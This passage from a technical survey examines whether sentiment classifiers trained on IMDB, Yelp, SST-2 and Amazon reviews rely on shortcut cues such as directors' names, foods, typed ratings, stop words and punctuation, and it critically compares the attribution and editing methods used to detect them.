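| Yelp | top 50 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| SST-2 | top 10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| SST-2 | top 50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Amazon kitchen | top 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
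| Amazon kitchen | top 50 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even at the end, raters judged 22 of the top 50 words for Yelp and 34 of the top 50 for SST-2 to be opinion words.

Three crowd workers judged each word by reading several sentences containing it and answering "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". If they said no, the word counted as a true shortcut. The workers agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement.

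A shortcut is a word that the model uses even though it doesn't express the reviewer's opinion. The raters knew nothing about the model's predictions, so their answers show only whether a word expresses the opinion, and most words in any review don't. Nouns drawn at random from Yelp reviews, such as "Tuesday" or "parking", might well score higher than 0.60. The rising shares therefore show that the procedure removes opinion words. The evidence that the model uses the remaining words has to come from the attention weights and the synonym test, both of which have weaknesses.

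Wang and colleagues also repeated the ranking with integrated gradients in place of attention. The raters accepted 30 of the top 50 Yelp words (0.60), compared with 28 (0.56) for attention. For the top ten, attention did better by one word. The two methods are about equally good at producing lists of words that don't express sentiment, but this comparison doesn't show whether either method is faithful to the model or whether the two lists contain the same words.

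### A film classifier applied to restaurant reviews

A more basic problem with the Yelp results is that they come from a classifier trained on film reviews rather than Yelp reviews. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2, then computed its attention scores on both SST-2 and the Yelp test reviews. The model never saw Yelp labels, so it couldn't have learned whether Yelp reviews that mention patios tend to be favourable. Film reviews can't have taught it much about food words such as "pancakes" either.

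The words could be on the list for other reasons. "Burgers" is presumably common on Yelp and rare in SST-2, so the frequency penalty alone lowers its SST-2 score and widens the gap between its scores on the two datasets. The model may also give some attention to any prominent noun, in which case "burgers" will get a positive score whenever the model labels the review positive.

The list could still help someone who wants to run a film classifier on restaurant reviews and needs to know which unfamiliar words might cause errors. But it is weak evidence about what Yelp classifiers rely on, even though people often have these words in mind when they say that such classifiers use foods as shortcuts. The kitchen results are sounder because that model could have learned to associate "Cuisinart" with praise. Wang and colleagues trained it on 80,000 kitchen reviews and used electronics reviews for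 comparison.

They also tested whether masking the accepted words makes a model more accurate on other kinds of reviews, using SST-2 and the two Amazon collections but not Yelp. When they masked the words in both training and testing, the SST-2 model's accuracy rose from 87.43% to 87.76% on kitchen reviews but fell from 84.30% to 83.74% on electronics reviews. On SST-2, the kitchen model's accuracy rose from 71.45% to 72.82% and the electronics model's from 73.05% to 74.08%. Between kitchen and electronics reviews, where accuracy was already above 98%, the gains were 0.4 points or less.

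The largest of these gains, 1.37 points, probably amounts to 12 sentences, because the two accuracies correspond exactly to 623 and 635 correct answers on the 872 sentences in SST-2's validation set. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs or a comparison with masking random words, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

The model correctly classified 99.15% of kitchen reviews containing one of the accepted words, both before and after retraining with those words masked. Brand names may well have been shortcuts for this model, but they seldom led it to misclassify reviews like those it was trained on.

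### Whether a second dataset can expose a shortcut

Comparing datasets can expose a shortcut only if at least one of them lacks it. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this is rarely the case when biases come from a shared way of labelling. Their objection applies to reviews, since reviewers on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon can all repeat their rating in the text. Anyone comparing these datasets would then mistake the typed rating for a genuine sign of sentiment.

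Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tested a related assumption, that differences in attribution reveal shortcuts that fail elsewhere. If so, a model should lose more accuracy on a new collection when its attributions there differ more from those on its training collection. They used IMDB, Amazon product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets, training on one collection and testing on another, which gave 12 pairs. For each pair, they averaged every word's integrated gradients over each collection and measured how much the two sets of averages differed.

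The differences in attribution were almost unrelated to the loss in performance. The correlation was 0.007 when Harkare and colleagues applied one model to both collections, 0.04 when they counted only words that occur in both, and 0.21 when they trained a separate model on each. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out a moderate relation. But they also give a reason to expect none for the shared words, because these are mostly general opinion words like "great", which have similar scores everywhere. Comparing only shared words leaves out the specialised words that the comparison was meant to include.

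They then tried to discourage shortcuts during training by penalising the quarter of words in each text with the highest attribution scores. Unlike Wang's group, they did not try to spare opinion words. They trained RoBERTa on three of the collections and tested it on the fourth, using F1, which combines precision and recall. For film reviews, choosing the words by attribution was no better than choosing them at random. With IMDB as the new collection, F1 differed from its value on the training collections by 0.017 with attribution and 0.016 with random choice. For tweets, the hardest case, the difference was smaller with attribution (0.244 compared with 0.261), but repeated runs varied by about as much as the two methods did.

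In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) also use a second dataset to define shortcuts. They object that Wang's group didn't measure how much a suspected shortcut harms performance on new data, and assumed that genuine words are harmless even if the model ignores their context. They therefore looked for any word or combination of words that works well on the original data and badly on new data, without asking people whether relying on it was reasonable.

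Their method starts with a text and masks its words one at a time, beginning with the lowest integrated-gradients score, until the prediction changes. The words that were still visible just before the change form a pattern, such as "don't" and "like" for a negative prediction. A pattern counts as a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

- More than half of the new texts that contain it get the associated label from the model.
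- When the model assigns that label to original texts that contain it, the label is correct more than 70% of the time.
- The model's F1 on new texts that contain it is more than 5 points below its F1 on all the new texts.

For sentiment, Haraguchi and colleagues applied this method to a RoBERTa model trained on tweets, with Amazon reviews as the new data. Nearly all the shortcuts they found were opinion words, including "worst", "poor", "Excellent" and "Perfect". The model labelled 97.5% of the Amazon reviews containing "worst" negative, and its F1 on them was 25.4 points below its overall F1 of 60.3. They attribute this largely to neutral reviews that mix praise and complaints, where the model relies on one opinion word and ignores the others.

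IMDB and Yelp both leave out the middle ratings, so a classifier that overreacts to "worst" would lose much less accuracy on their test sets, and the problem could go unnoticed. The absence of names from the list is only weak evidence that classifiers don't rely on them, because Haraguchi and colleagues considered only patterns that occur in at least 100 of the new texts, and few directors are mentioned that often in reviews of household goods.

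### What researchers have measured about "Spielberg"

The studies by Wang's and Haraguchi's groups use "Spielberg" only as an example. The measurements come from two other studies, which both used sentences about films instead of full IMDB reviews.

Wang and Culotta trained a bag-of-words logistic regression and collected the 366 words with the largest weights. They labelled 264 of these by hand, and judged 90, about a third, to be spurious, meaning that they didn't express sentiment, and the other 174 to be genuine. The spurious words that favoured a positive label included "Spielberg" and "animated". In sentences from Amazon's Kindle store, the spurious share was higher, with 119 spurious words and 100 genuine ones.

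They trained their classifier of spurious and genuine words on these labels, and also gave it each word's weight in the sentiment model. They matched contexts by comparing BERT embeddings of only the five words on either side. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.776 for the film words and 0.657 for the Kindle words. When they trained the classifier on words from one collection and tested it on the other, the AUC was 0.741 for film and 0.699 for Kindle. Someone could therefore label a few hundred words once and reuse the labels, with moderate accuracy, for another kind of review.

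The similarity of the matched contexts was more informative than the average difference between their labels. In the film version of the word classifier, average similarity had a coefficient of 1.3 and the label difference had 0.8. The classifier is therefore a less direct test of causation than its design suggests, because it relies partly on how closely a word's context can be matched.

Wang and Culotta then measured how much the spurious words mattered. They divided test sentences into a minority group, where a spurious word points to the wrong label (such as a negative sentence that mentions Spielberg), and a majority group, where it points to the right one. As they removed words from the sentiment model, starting with those most likely to be spurious, the AUC for the minority group rose by up to 20 points on film sentences and 30 on Kindle sentences. For the majority group, it fell by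 about 20 points on both. Overall performance gradually fell because the majority group was larger.

This is direct evidence that a sentiment model used spurious words, since removing them changed its performance in the expected direction in both groups. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this because the words help more often than they hurt. But the test removed a whole set of words, not "Spielberg" alone, and the model was much simpler than BERT. The groups also contained only sentences with strongly weighted words. Other words can outweigh a name more easily in a full IMDB review, which has hundreds of them, than in a single sentence.

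Wang and Culotta also tried a simpler remedy, keeping only words from a dictionary of opinion words. It did worse than their method, partly because the dictionary missed words that express an opinion about one kind of product, such as "typo" in book reviews. It also didn't distinguish praise for a film's jokes from a complaint that the film is a joke.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues gave RoBERTa each word of its vocabulary on its own and recorded which other words had the most similar embeddings, both before and after training it on SST-2. Before training, the nearest neighbours of "spielberg" included "spiegel", "goldberg" and "iceberg". Afterwards, they included words of praise such as "exquisite", "remarkable" and "lasting".

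In SST-2, 92% of the training examples that contain the name are positive. But many of these examples are overlapping fragments of the same sentences, so the figure may be based on few reviews.

To find other such words, Chew and colleagues defined a spurious score. It compares the 100 nearest neighbours before training with the 100 afterwards:

score = (1/100) Σ |f(neighbourᵢ before) − f(neighbourᵢ after)|

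Here f is the probability that a reference model assigns to a positive label when given a single word. A word whose neighbours change from neutral to strongly positive gets a high score. They tested the score on Amazon reviews filtered so that every review containing "movie" was negative. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on ordinary ones, while "film", which was not used in the filtering, scored 0.03 both times, so the score does respond to a very strong correlation.

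The results for natural correlations are less clear. Human raters accepted as spurious 60% of the ten SST-2 words that Chew and colleagues' method scored highest, and 53% of the top 50, compared with 40% and 32% for the method from Wang's group. Chew and colleagues also needed no second dataset. But the accepted words include "not", "problem", "void" and "bottom", even though a good classifier has to use "not" and "problem" often comes with a complaint.

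The change in neighbours shows that "spielberg" acquired a favourable meaning when RoBERTa read it alone. In a sentence, the network adjusts each word's embedding to its context, and the opinion words may decide the prediction regardless of the name. None of the studies described here measured how often the prediction flips when other directors' names replace "Spielberg" in full IMDB reviews, so they don't show how much the name affects a modern IMDB classifier.

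### Topics in full IMDB and Yelp reviews

Zhou and colleagues studied full reviews from both sites, but they looked at topics instead of single words and didn't use attribution. They had GPT-3.5 mark whether each IMDB review discusses acting, comedy or music, and whether each Yelp review discusses food, price or service. On restaurant reviews that people had already marked for service, GPT-3.5 matched their labels 90.4% of the time. Yelp reviews that discuss food were mostly positive, and those that discuss service were more often negative, so topics correlate with labels in the data.

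To see whether a classifier uses a topic, they compared its accuracy on reviews with and without it, separately for each label:

bias = (accuracy on positive reviews with the topic − accuracy on other positive reviews) − (accuracy on negative reviews with the topic − accuracy on other negative reviews)

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95% of positive reviews that discuss music and 92% of other positive reviews, but only 82% of negative reviews that discuss music and 91% of other negative reviews. Its accuracy on music reviews differs by 3 points for positive reviews and −9 points for negative ones, so the bias is 3 − (−9) = 12 points. Zhou and colleagues reported that DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a bias of 12.07 for music, 3.70 for acting and 2.51 for comedy when trained on IMDB.

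The figure for music is the best evidence in these studies that a topic affects a classifier trained on full IMDB reviews, but it has another possible explanation. Negative reviews that mention music may be harder to classify because they praise the soundtrack of an otherwise bad film. A model that relied only on opinion words would then make the same mistakes.

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed all the negative reviews that discuss a topic from the training data, which should strengthen any shortcut. The bias rose to 8.69 for acting and 5.14 for comedy, but fell to 8.25 for music. The imbalance between positive and negative reviews in training therefore can't be the only cause of the high figure for music.

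A topic can also account for much of the link between an opinion word and the label. *CausalSent* (2025) reports that IMDB reviews containing "love" are positive 18.4% more often, but estimates the word's own effect at only 2.9%. In many of the reviews it examines, "love" isn't directed at the film. We can't check the estimate against a known answer, but it shows why a high rank for "love" would be hard to interpret, since the model may be responding to someone's love of the film or to a love story.

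Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 test found that BERT used none of the candidate features on IMDB, but this does not show that classifiers ignore topics. The eight features they could test were all groups of opinion words, such as "bad" and "worst" or "superb" and "excellent", so the test did not cover names, foods or genres. Editing out the opinion words while keeping the meaning lowered the probability of the associated label by only 0.67 percentage points on average. This suggests that BERT can recognise an opinion in different words, as the synonym test of Wang's group assumes for genuine words. The result comes from a single training run.

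Classifiers trained on IMDB can also do well where film topics don't help. Harkare and colleagues trained RoBERTa on IMDB alone and got an F1 of 0.933 on other IMDB reviews and 0.938 on Amazon product reviews. The model must have learned enough general opinion words to classify product reviews without relying on directors and genres. It could still use them in film reviews, and the Amazon score wouldn't reveal this, because a name that never appears in a product review can't mislead the model there.

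Corpus-wide attribution on IMDB has also picked out ratings that reviewers typed into their text. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) grouped reviews by the words with the highest attribution scores, and one group had "10", "4", "3" and "/" among its top terms.

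## Ratings typed into IMDB reviews

Some IMDB reviewers type the score they gave the film into their review, for instance by ending with "7/10". The dataset's labels come from the same scores, so a classifier can predict the label from the typed number with little use of the rest of the text. The evidence that classifiers use this cue is stronger than the evidence for directors' names or film topics, because researchers have counted typed ratings in the data and changed them to see how a classifier responds.

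The problem predates the IMDB dataset. In *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) labelled 2,053 film reviews from a newsgroup archive as positive or negative by extracting the ratings that reviewers had typed. In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) removed explicit ratings from film reviews before people or classifiers judged the text. Maas and colleagues evidently left the ratings in when they built the IMDB dataset in 2011.

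### How common they are

In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova searched IMDB for wording such as "8/10", "8 out of", "give it a 3" and "2 stars". At least 12% of reviews matched, which would be about 6,000 of the 50,000 labelled reviews. The matches were spread evenly across the training and test sets and across positive and negative reviews.

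The search would miss phrases like "a solid seven" and wrongly include ones like "three out of the four leads", so 12% is an estimate rather than a strict minimum. The same search matched 245 (9.8%) of 2,500 test reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative.

### Finding a small edit that changes the prediction

Ross and colleagues came across the ratings while testing MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing), their system for rewriting reviews. Its rewrites are meant to explain why a classifier chose one label instead of the other, so they change as little of the original as possible. They examined a RoBERTa-large classifier with 95.9% accuracy and kept it fixed throughout.

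Ross and colleagues first trained an editor for MiCE. They hid 20% to 55% of the words in each training review, choosing those with the largest gradient norms, and put the review's label in front of the remaining text. They then trained T5, a language model that can fill gaps in text, to restore the hidden words. This teaches the editor which words suit a positive or a negative review.

To rewrite a review, MiCE hides the highest-scoring words, puts the opposite label in front and has the editor fill the gaps. It uses binary search to look for the smallest share of hidden words that flips the prediction. For each share, the editor produces 15 versions, and if none has worked, the three most promising go into the next round. The search takes about 15 seconds per review. MiCE flipped the prediction for all 5,000 IMDB reviews in the test, but when the editor was never given any labels, the edits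 were about twice as large, at 36.9% of the words.

One review praises a war film for its characters and "outstanding acting abilities" and ends with "7/10". MiCE replaced the score with "4/10", and the prediction changed from positive to negative even though the prose still praised the film.

To find out whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. For each word they compared its share of the removals with its share of the original text:

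removal ratio = (removals of the word / all removals) ÷ (occurrences of the word / all words)

If "4/10" made up one in 10,000 words but one in 200 removals, its ratio would be 50. They calculated a similar ratio for insertions and left out words with fewer than ten occurrences. These words had the highest ratios:

| New prediction | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
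| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Edits that change the prediction to positive remove low scores, and edits that change it to negative remove high scores. Ross and colleagues suggest that when a review contains a score, the classifier may base its prediction on that number alone.

The list is weaker evidence than the war-film example. In a review of average length, 5% is about 11 words, so a score may have been only one of several changes, and the ratios don't show how often changing the score alone was enough. The 902 edits are also the 18% that were easiest to make, which likely favors reviews that depend on their score over those with long, consistent prose. The inserted words also partly reflect the editor, which learned from IMDB to associate "10" with positive reviews.

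The editor gives MiCE one advantage over word attribution, which can only score words already in the text. MiCE can show that a classifier would respond to "10" in a review that never mentions a score. Ross and colleagues tested this on a reading-comprehension classifier after planting a telltale phrase near the correct answer in 10% of its training examples. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of the edits, although planting it had left the classifier's accuracy unchanged at 84%.

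### Changing only the rating

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran the more direct test. They trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews, selected 100 test reviews that all contained a rating, and edited nothing else:

| Edit to the rating | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Removed | 9% |
| Replaced with 10 minus the rating | 34% |
| Replaced with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

Removing the rating left the classifier's prediction unchanged for 91 of the 100 reviews, presumably because the prose pointed to the same label. When the rating was reversed to conflict with the prose, the prediction followed the rating in about a third of the reviews. A cue can therefore have a strong effect on the classifier but seldom be necessary, because reviewers' prose usually agrees with their scores.

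Most predictions, 62 in all, stayed the same even with the most extreme opposite score, so this classifier did not generally rely on the number alone. In some of those 62 reviews, the number may not have been part of the classifier's input, because BERT normally takes in at most 512 tokens and a score at the end of a very long review can fall outside that limit.

The second edit is fairly mild, since it turns 4/10 into 6/10, one of the middle ratings that the dataset leaves out. The extreme scores flipped only four more predictions than it did, and in a sample of 100 that difference could be chance.

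The sample size matters most for the smallest figure, 9 flips in 100 reviews, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report how many predictions flip when they remove some other word from the same reviews, but in their test of a classifier of offensive tweets, masking a random word flipped 1.8% of predictions. Film reviews are much longer than tweets, so a random word probably matters even less in them, and the 9% is likely to be a real effect.

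The same percentages may not apply to a classifier trained on the whole dataset. If 12% of the 5,000 training reviews contained a rating, this BERT learned from about 600 such reviews, whereas the full training set would have about 3,000. More examples could strengthen the learned link between the rating and the label, but they would also make the classifier better at interpreting the prose.

These measurements date from 2020 to 2022, and the more recent work on IMDB omits ratings. The 2026 test by Ravuru and Srivastava covered only opinion words, although their procedure favours any pattern that is common and closely tied to one label. One of their candidates, a pattern for "amazing" and "astonishing", occurred in 7% of positive reviews, and 83% of the reviews that contained it were positive. A pattern for scores of 4/10 or lower should have done much better, so the language model that generated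 the candidates probably never produced one.

### Which methods pick out the rating

The edits had shown that ratings affect the classifier, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the same 100 reviews to compare attribution methods. They counted how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring words. Such a number appeared in 64% of the reviews with the plain gradient, 78% with integrated gradients, and 1.7% when words were chosen at random.

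They also proposed a combined method, training-feature attribution. Its starting point is instance attribution, which looks for the training examples that did most to produce a prediction, instead of the important words in the review itself. Someone then has to work out what those examples have in common, which is slow with long reviews. Training-feature attribution scores the words inside them. In one version, I(t, r) stands for the influence of training review r on the prediction for test review t, and the score of word j in the training review comes from the gradient

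∂I(t, r) / ∂xⱼ

where xⱼ is the word's embedding. A high score means that a small change to this word would alter how much the training review contributes to the prediction.

For each test review, Pezeshkpour and colleagues took the 10% of training reviews with the most influence and the 10% with the least, kept the top word from each, and listed the five most frequent. They chose the training reviews either by an estimate of their influence or by how similar their embeddings were to the test review's. In a third way of picking words, they trained a bag-of-words classifier to tell the two groups of training reviews apart and kept the words with the largest weights. The table gives the share of test reviews for which a number reached the top five:

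| How they picked the words | Similar training reviews | Influential training reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 84% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 53% | 78% |
| Bag-of-words classifier | 99% | 48% |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that the combined methods generally find ratings more often than attribution on the test review alone. A small user study with planted words also favoured a combined method. But only three of the six combinations beat integrated gradients, two did worse than the plain gradient, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would reach 99%.

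The 99% figure comes from the version that compares training reviews that resemble the test review with training reviews that don't. If the test review contains a score, the similar reviews may well contain scores too, and the bag-of-words classifier will use them to tell the two groups apart. The figure therefore shows that BERT's embeddings group reviews with scores together, but it doesn't show that the score decided the prediction.

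The percentages for two statistics computed from the training data alone are much lower than the others, but not comparable with them. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) gets 20%, and the competency score, the z-statistic from Gardner and colleagues, gets 0%. Each statistic produces a single list of words for the whole dataset, so 20% means that one of PMI's top five words was a number. The other percentages count reviews, all of which were known to contain a rating. The competency score had no numbers in its top five, but it did have rating words in its top ten.

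Single-word counts understate how strongly a complete score correlates with one label. The token "10" occurs in both "10/10" and "2/10", and "3" can come from a bad score or from a description of a film with three heroes.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues selected reviews that contain a rating, so anyone using their set-up must already suspect ratings. Ebert and colleagues tried to discover the pattern without that suspicion. They trained BERT on IMDB to 93% accuracy, sampled the 2,500 reviews it had labelled negative, and scored every token with the L2 gradient norm. They kept the five highest scores in each review and used a standard clustering procedure to sort the reviews into five groups with similar high-scoring tokens.

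Four of the groups centred on words like "terrible", "worst" and "boring". The fifth, with 5% of the reviews, was dominated by digits and a slash. Of its reviews, 98% contained a typed rating (a precision of 0.98), and it held half of all the sampled reviews with a rating (a recall of 0.50). With 20 groups instead of five, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.47. With five groups, clustering the reviews by PMI or by BERT's own summary embedding reached a precision of at most 0.12, barely above the 0.098 expected from picking reviews at random. The researchers found the same pattern with scores from 7 to 10 among reviews that BERT had labelled positive.

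Most rating reviews outside the digit group had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens. In these reviews, BERT may have relied on the prose, or the gradient norm may have understated the effect of the rating. Reversing the ratings in both sets of reviews would help distinguish these explanations, but Ebert and colleagues didn't edit the reviews.

The two studies got different results for integrated gradients. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test, it found a number more often than the plain gradient did, but when Ebert and colleagues clustered reviews by its scores, precision fell to 0.13 and recall to 0.16. The first test requires only one number among the top five tokens, while clustering works only if digits outweigh the other tokens in many reviews. The classifiers were also trained on different data. Still, a developer who had only the clusters from integrated gradients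 could easily have concluded that the classifier gave ratings no special weight.

### Whether a typed rating is an artefact

Unlike "Spielberg" or "horror", a typed rating expresses the reviewer's opinion, and more plainly than most of the prose. Changing "9/10" to "2/10" may well change a reader's judgment of the review's sentiment. If so, the label is not invariant to the rating, and the correlation between them is not spurious by Eisenstein's standard.

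A typed rating may even be a better guide to the reviewer's opinion than the prose. Pang and Lee quote the critic Dennis Schwartz, who says that his reviews sometimes don't reflect his overall impression of a film, which he hopes to capture in the grade. A person who types "2/10" has also almost certainly given the film two stars on the site, so the dataset would label the review negative whatever else the person wrote. When BERT switched its prediction after a rating was reversed, the new prediction was arguably the better guess about the label.

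Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the rating an artefact because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from prose that doesn't already contain the answer. A classifier can label a review containing "8/10" correctly without learning whether "relentless" is praise or a complaint, and its accuracy doesn't show whether it understood the review. What it learned about ratings doesn't help it classify texts without them.

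People don't seem to need the rating either. Pang and Lee read pairs of reviews by the same critic, with the ratings removed, and judged which was more favourable. They were right about all 50 pairs whose ratings differed by at least one and a half stars. The gap is similar in IMDB, where positive and negative reviews are at least three points apart on a ten-point scale. However, Pang and Lee were the only readers, and comparing two reviews by one critic is easier than judging a single review by a stranger.

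I expect most people would accept both arguments once the purpose is clear. The typed rating is legitimate evidence of what an IMDB user thought of a film, so it would be odd to ignore it when predicting that opinion. But if the purpose is to test whether a machine can interpret opinionated prose, the rating reveals the answer, and it makes sense to remove it, as Pang and Lee did.

Using a rating's digit without its scale would be wrong for either purpose, because a 4 is a poor score out of ten and a good one out of five. Ebert and colleagues searched for ratings on both scales, so they evidently expected to find both in IMDB. A bare "4" was among the words that MiCE inserted most disproportionately to make a prediction negative, so the classifier may react to the digit regardless of the scale. Comparing its predictions for "4/10" and "4/5" in otherwise identical reviews would settle this,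 but none of these studies did so.

### The same cue on Yelp

Yelp reviewers can type "5 stars" just as IMDB users type "10/10", and the number would likewise reveal the label. But there seems to be no published count of typed ratings in the Yelp dataset, and no test of how removing or reversing them affects a Yelp classifier's predictions. Ebert and colleagues included "stars" in their search patterns but applied the patterns only to IMDB.

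The closest evidence comes from Ravuru and Srivastava, who trained BERT on IMDB film reviews and got 92.07% accuracy on IMDB and 91.41% on Yelp. Scores out of ten are presumably rare in restaurant reviews, so this classifier could classify them accurately without such scores. The result doesn't show how a classifier trained on Yelp treats "5 stars".

Counting typed ratings in Yelp reviews would take some care. "A five-star hotel" describes the hotel's category, and "I'd give zero stars if I could" mentions a rating that the site doesn't offer. A 4 also counts as negative on IMDB but positive on Yelp.

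## Punctuation, function words, style and review length

Names, foods and typed ratings appear in a review as particular words. A classifier could also respond to how people write, such as how often they use "not", how formal they sound or how long their reviews are. Word attribution is less suited to finding these cues because each word may contribute very little. Much of the evidence comes from tweets or sentence pairs and may not apply to reviews.

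### Classifiers that see only stop words

Stop words are very common words, such as "and", "of" and "the", that text-processing programs often discard because they carry little content. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, tested whether they predict sentiment anyway. They deleted all other words from each review, shuffled the stop words so that word order couldn't help, and trained BERT on the result. They also calculated a simpler score:

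f(x) = Σ log(P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ))

P(xᵢ) is the word xᵢ's share of all stop words in positive training reviews, and Q(xᵢ) is its share in negative ones. The classifier is a bag-of-words model whose weights come from counting. If "not" made up 1.0% of the stop words in positive reviews and 1.5% in negative ones, each "not" would add −0.41 to a review's score. The model labels a review positive if its total score is above zero.

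| Method | IMDB accuracy | Yelp accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 94.2% | 97.6% |
| BERT, shuffled stop words | 68.7% | 77.3% |
| Counting score, stop words | 64.3% | 70.4% |

On two collections of shorter film-review texts, BERT reached only about 60% accuracy from stop words, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably because a single sentence contains so few stop words.

It's unclear how much of the 77.3% on Yelp comes from words like "of" and "the". Liusie and colleagues took their stop words from NLTK, a software library whose standard list includes "no", "not" and "very". These words help to express opinions, and "not" may well be more common in complaints. A shuffled review also keeps the same number of stop words, which indicates roughly how long the review was. BERT could use this information, but the counting score largely can't, because a longer review makes the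 total larger without changing its sign.

These accuracies show that the data contain the correlation. To see whether an ordinary classifier learns it, Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on full IMDB reviews and tested it on shuffled stop words. It got 57.7% right, well above chance for 25,000 test reviews. But shuffled stop words are very different from the reviews it was trained on, so this result doesn't show how much stop words affect its predictions on normal text.

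Liusie and colleagues also looked for harm on other kinds of text. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2% on IMDB to 82.1% on film reviews from another site and 71.2% on tweets labelled by emotion. The accuracy of a network with the same design but no pre-training on general text fell from 88.2% to 73.7% and 59.1%. They then sorted the tweets by the counting score, using the word shares from IMDB. The predictions of the network without pre-training followed this order much more closely than the true labels did, which suggests that it applied the IMDB association to tweets. BERT's predictions showed only a mild effect.

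This is reasonable evidence that stop words misled the network that had no pre-training, but the sorting doesn't show how many errors they caused. Other words that tend to accompany particular stop words could also produce some of the pattern. BERT's 23-point loss on tweets must have other causes too, since tweets differ from film reviews in almost every way.

An attribution ranking would probably miss a cue like this. A 230-token review might contain 100 stop words. If each contributed +0.005 to the output, they would add 0.5 in total, more than an opinion word that contributed 0.3, but none would rank among the five highest-scoring words. Adding up the scores of all the stop words in each review would show their combined effect, at least if the attribution method satisfies completeness. The corpus-ranking studies of sentiment classifiers looked at words one at a time.

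### Exclamation marks and full stops

The clearest attribution result on punctuation comes from tweets. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic, and looked for high-scoring tokens in the tweets it misclassified. They found the full stop, the colon and "&", among others, using integrated gradients, and "!" using their combined method, which scores words in influential training examples. They then replaced each of these tokens with a placeholder and counted how many predictions changed.

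| Hidden token | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| "the" | 12.7% |
| "is" | 12.5% |
| "." | 12.1% |
| ":" | 11.1% |
| "!" | 7.6% |
| A random token | 1.8% |

The exclamation mark clearly mattered more than a random token, but less than "the" or a full stop. The same may not be true of reviews, which are much longer and are labelled for sentiment rather than toxicity. An exclamation mark can make an insult sound more aggressive, but it could just as easily accompany praise for a film.

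None of the IMDB and Yelp studies discussed here measured how removing exclamation marks, quotation marks, or the HTML line-break codes left in the raw IMDB text changes predictions. The slash is the only mark that attribution has highlighted on IMDB, and it appeared alongside digits in typed ratings, so it is evidence about ratings rather than punctuation in general.

Even if "!" scored highly on IMDB, the score would be hard to interpret. The mark can express feeling, as in "What a film!", and readers may take it as enthusiasm. It could also be more common under one label because of who writes the reviews, and a classifier might then use it as a shortcut. The score could also be related to how transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and most current language models, process a sentence.

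Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that language models collect information about the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it. They identified a direction in the model's internal numbers that runs from negative to positive sentiment. They then tested Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on film-review sentences that contained a comma and that it had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, although commas have no sentiment of their own. Removing random directions at every token changed the results by less than 1%.

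The effect may be larger in long texts. In short artificial stories about whether people like parties, Tigges and colleagues compared the influence of a statement with that of the full stop after it. The full stop had 0.29 times as much influence as the statement when no irrelevant text followed, and 1.15 times as much when 22 irrelevant tokens did. IMDB reviews are much longer than these stories, but Tigges and colleagues didn't test IMDB or Yelp reviews, and their models weren't trained as sentiment classifiers.

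A high attention weight on a comma might therefore mean that the network is retrieving information about "loved" or "hated" that it stored at the comma's position. This makes attention rankings like the one by Wang's group especially easy to misread. Gradient methods score the comma's original embedding, not what the network later stores at its position, but changing that embedding could still disrupt the storage. A high score for either reason would not show that commas predict a label in the training data.

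*Let's Eat Grandma* (2021) reports that leading models for representing sentences did not distinguish between sentences with and without punctuation. This need not contradict the result for Pythia. If the comma is missing from the start, the network can store the information at another token, whereas Tigges and colleagues left the comma in place and erased the information the network had stored there. To test a review classifier for an exclamation-mark shortcut, we could replace every "!" with a full stop, which changes the mark without removing it.

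### Why word scores can't show the effect of length

Length is a property of the whole review, so its effect can't be attributed to any single word. Suppose a bag-of-words model has learned that long reviews are usually negative and subtracts 0.002 for every word. The penalty for a 500-word review totals 1.0, more than the 0.9 that "disappointing" subtracted in the Spielberg example. In a list of attributions, however, the score for "disappointing" would be 450 times as large as the length penalty on any one word.

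Integrated gradients can leave out the effect of review length. The baseline must have as many positions as the review, so any effect of length is included in the model's output for the baseline, and the word scores add up to only the difference between that output and the output for the review. For example, a model might give an empty baseline a 0.55 probability of being positive if it has 100 positions and 0.45 if it has 500. If the model gives two reviews of these lengths a probability of 0.30, their word scores add up to −0.25 and −0.15. The difference of 0.10 between the baselines doesn't appear in any word's score.

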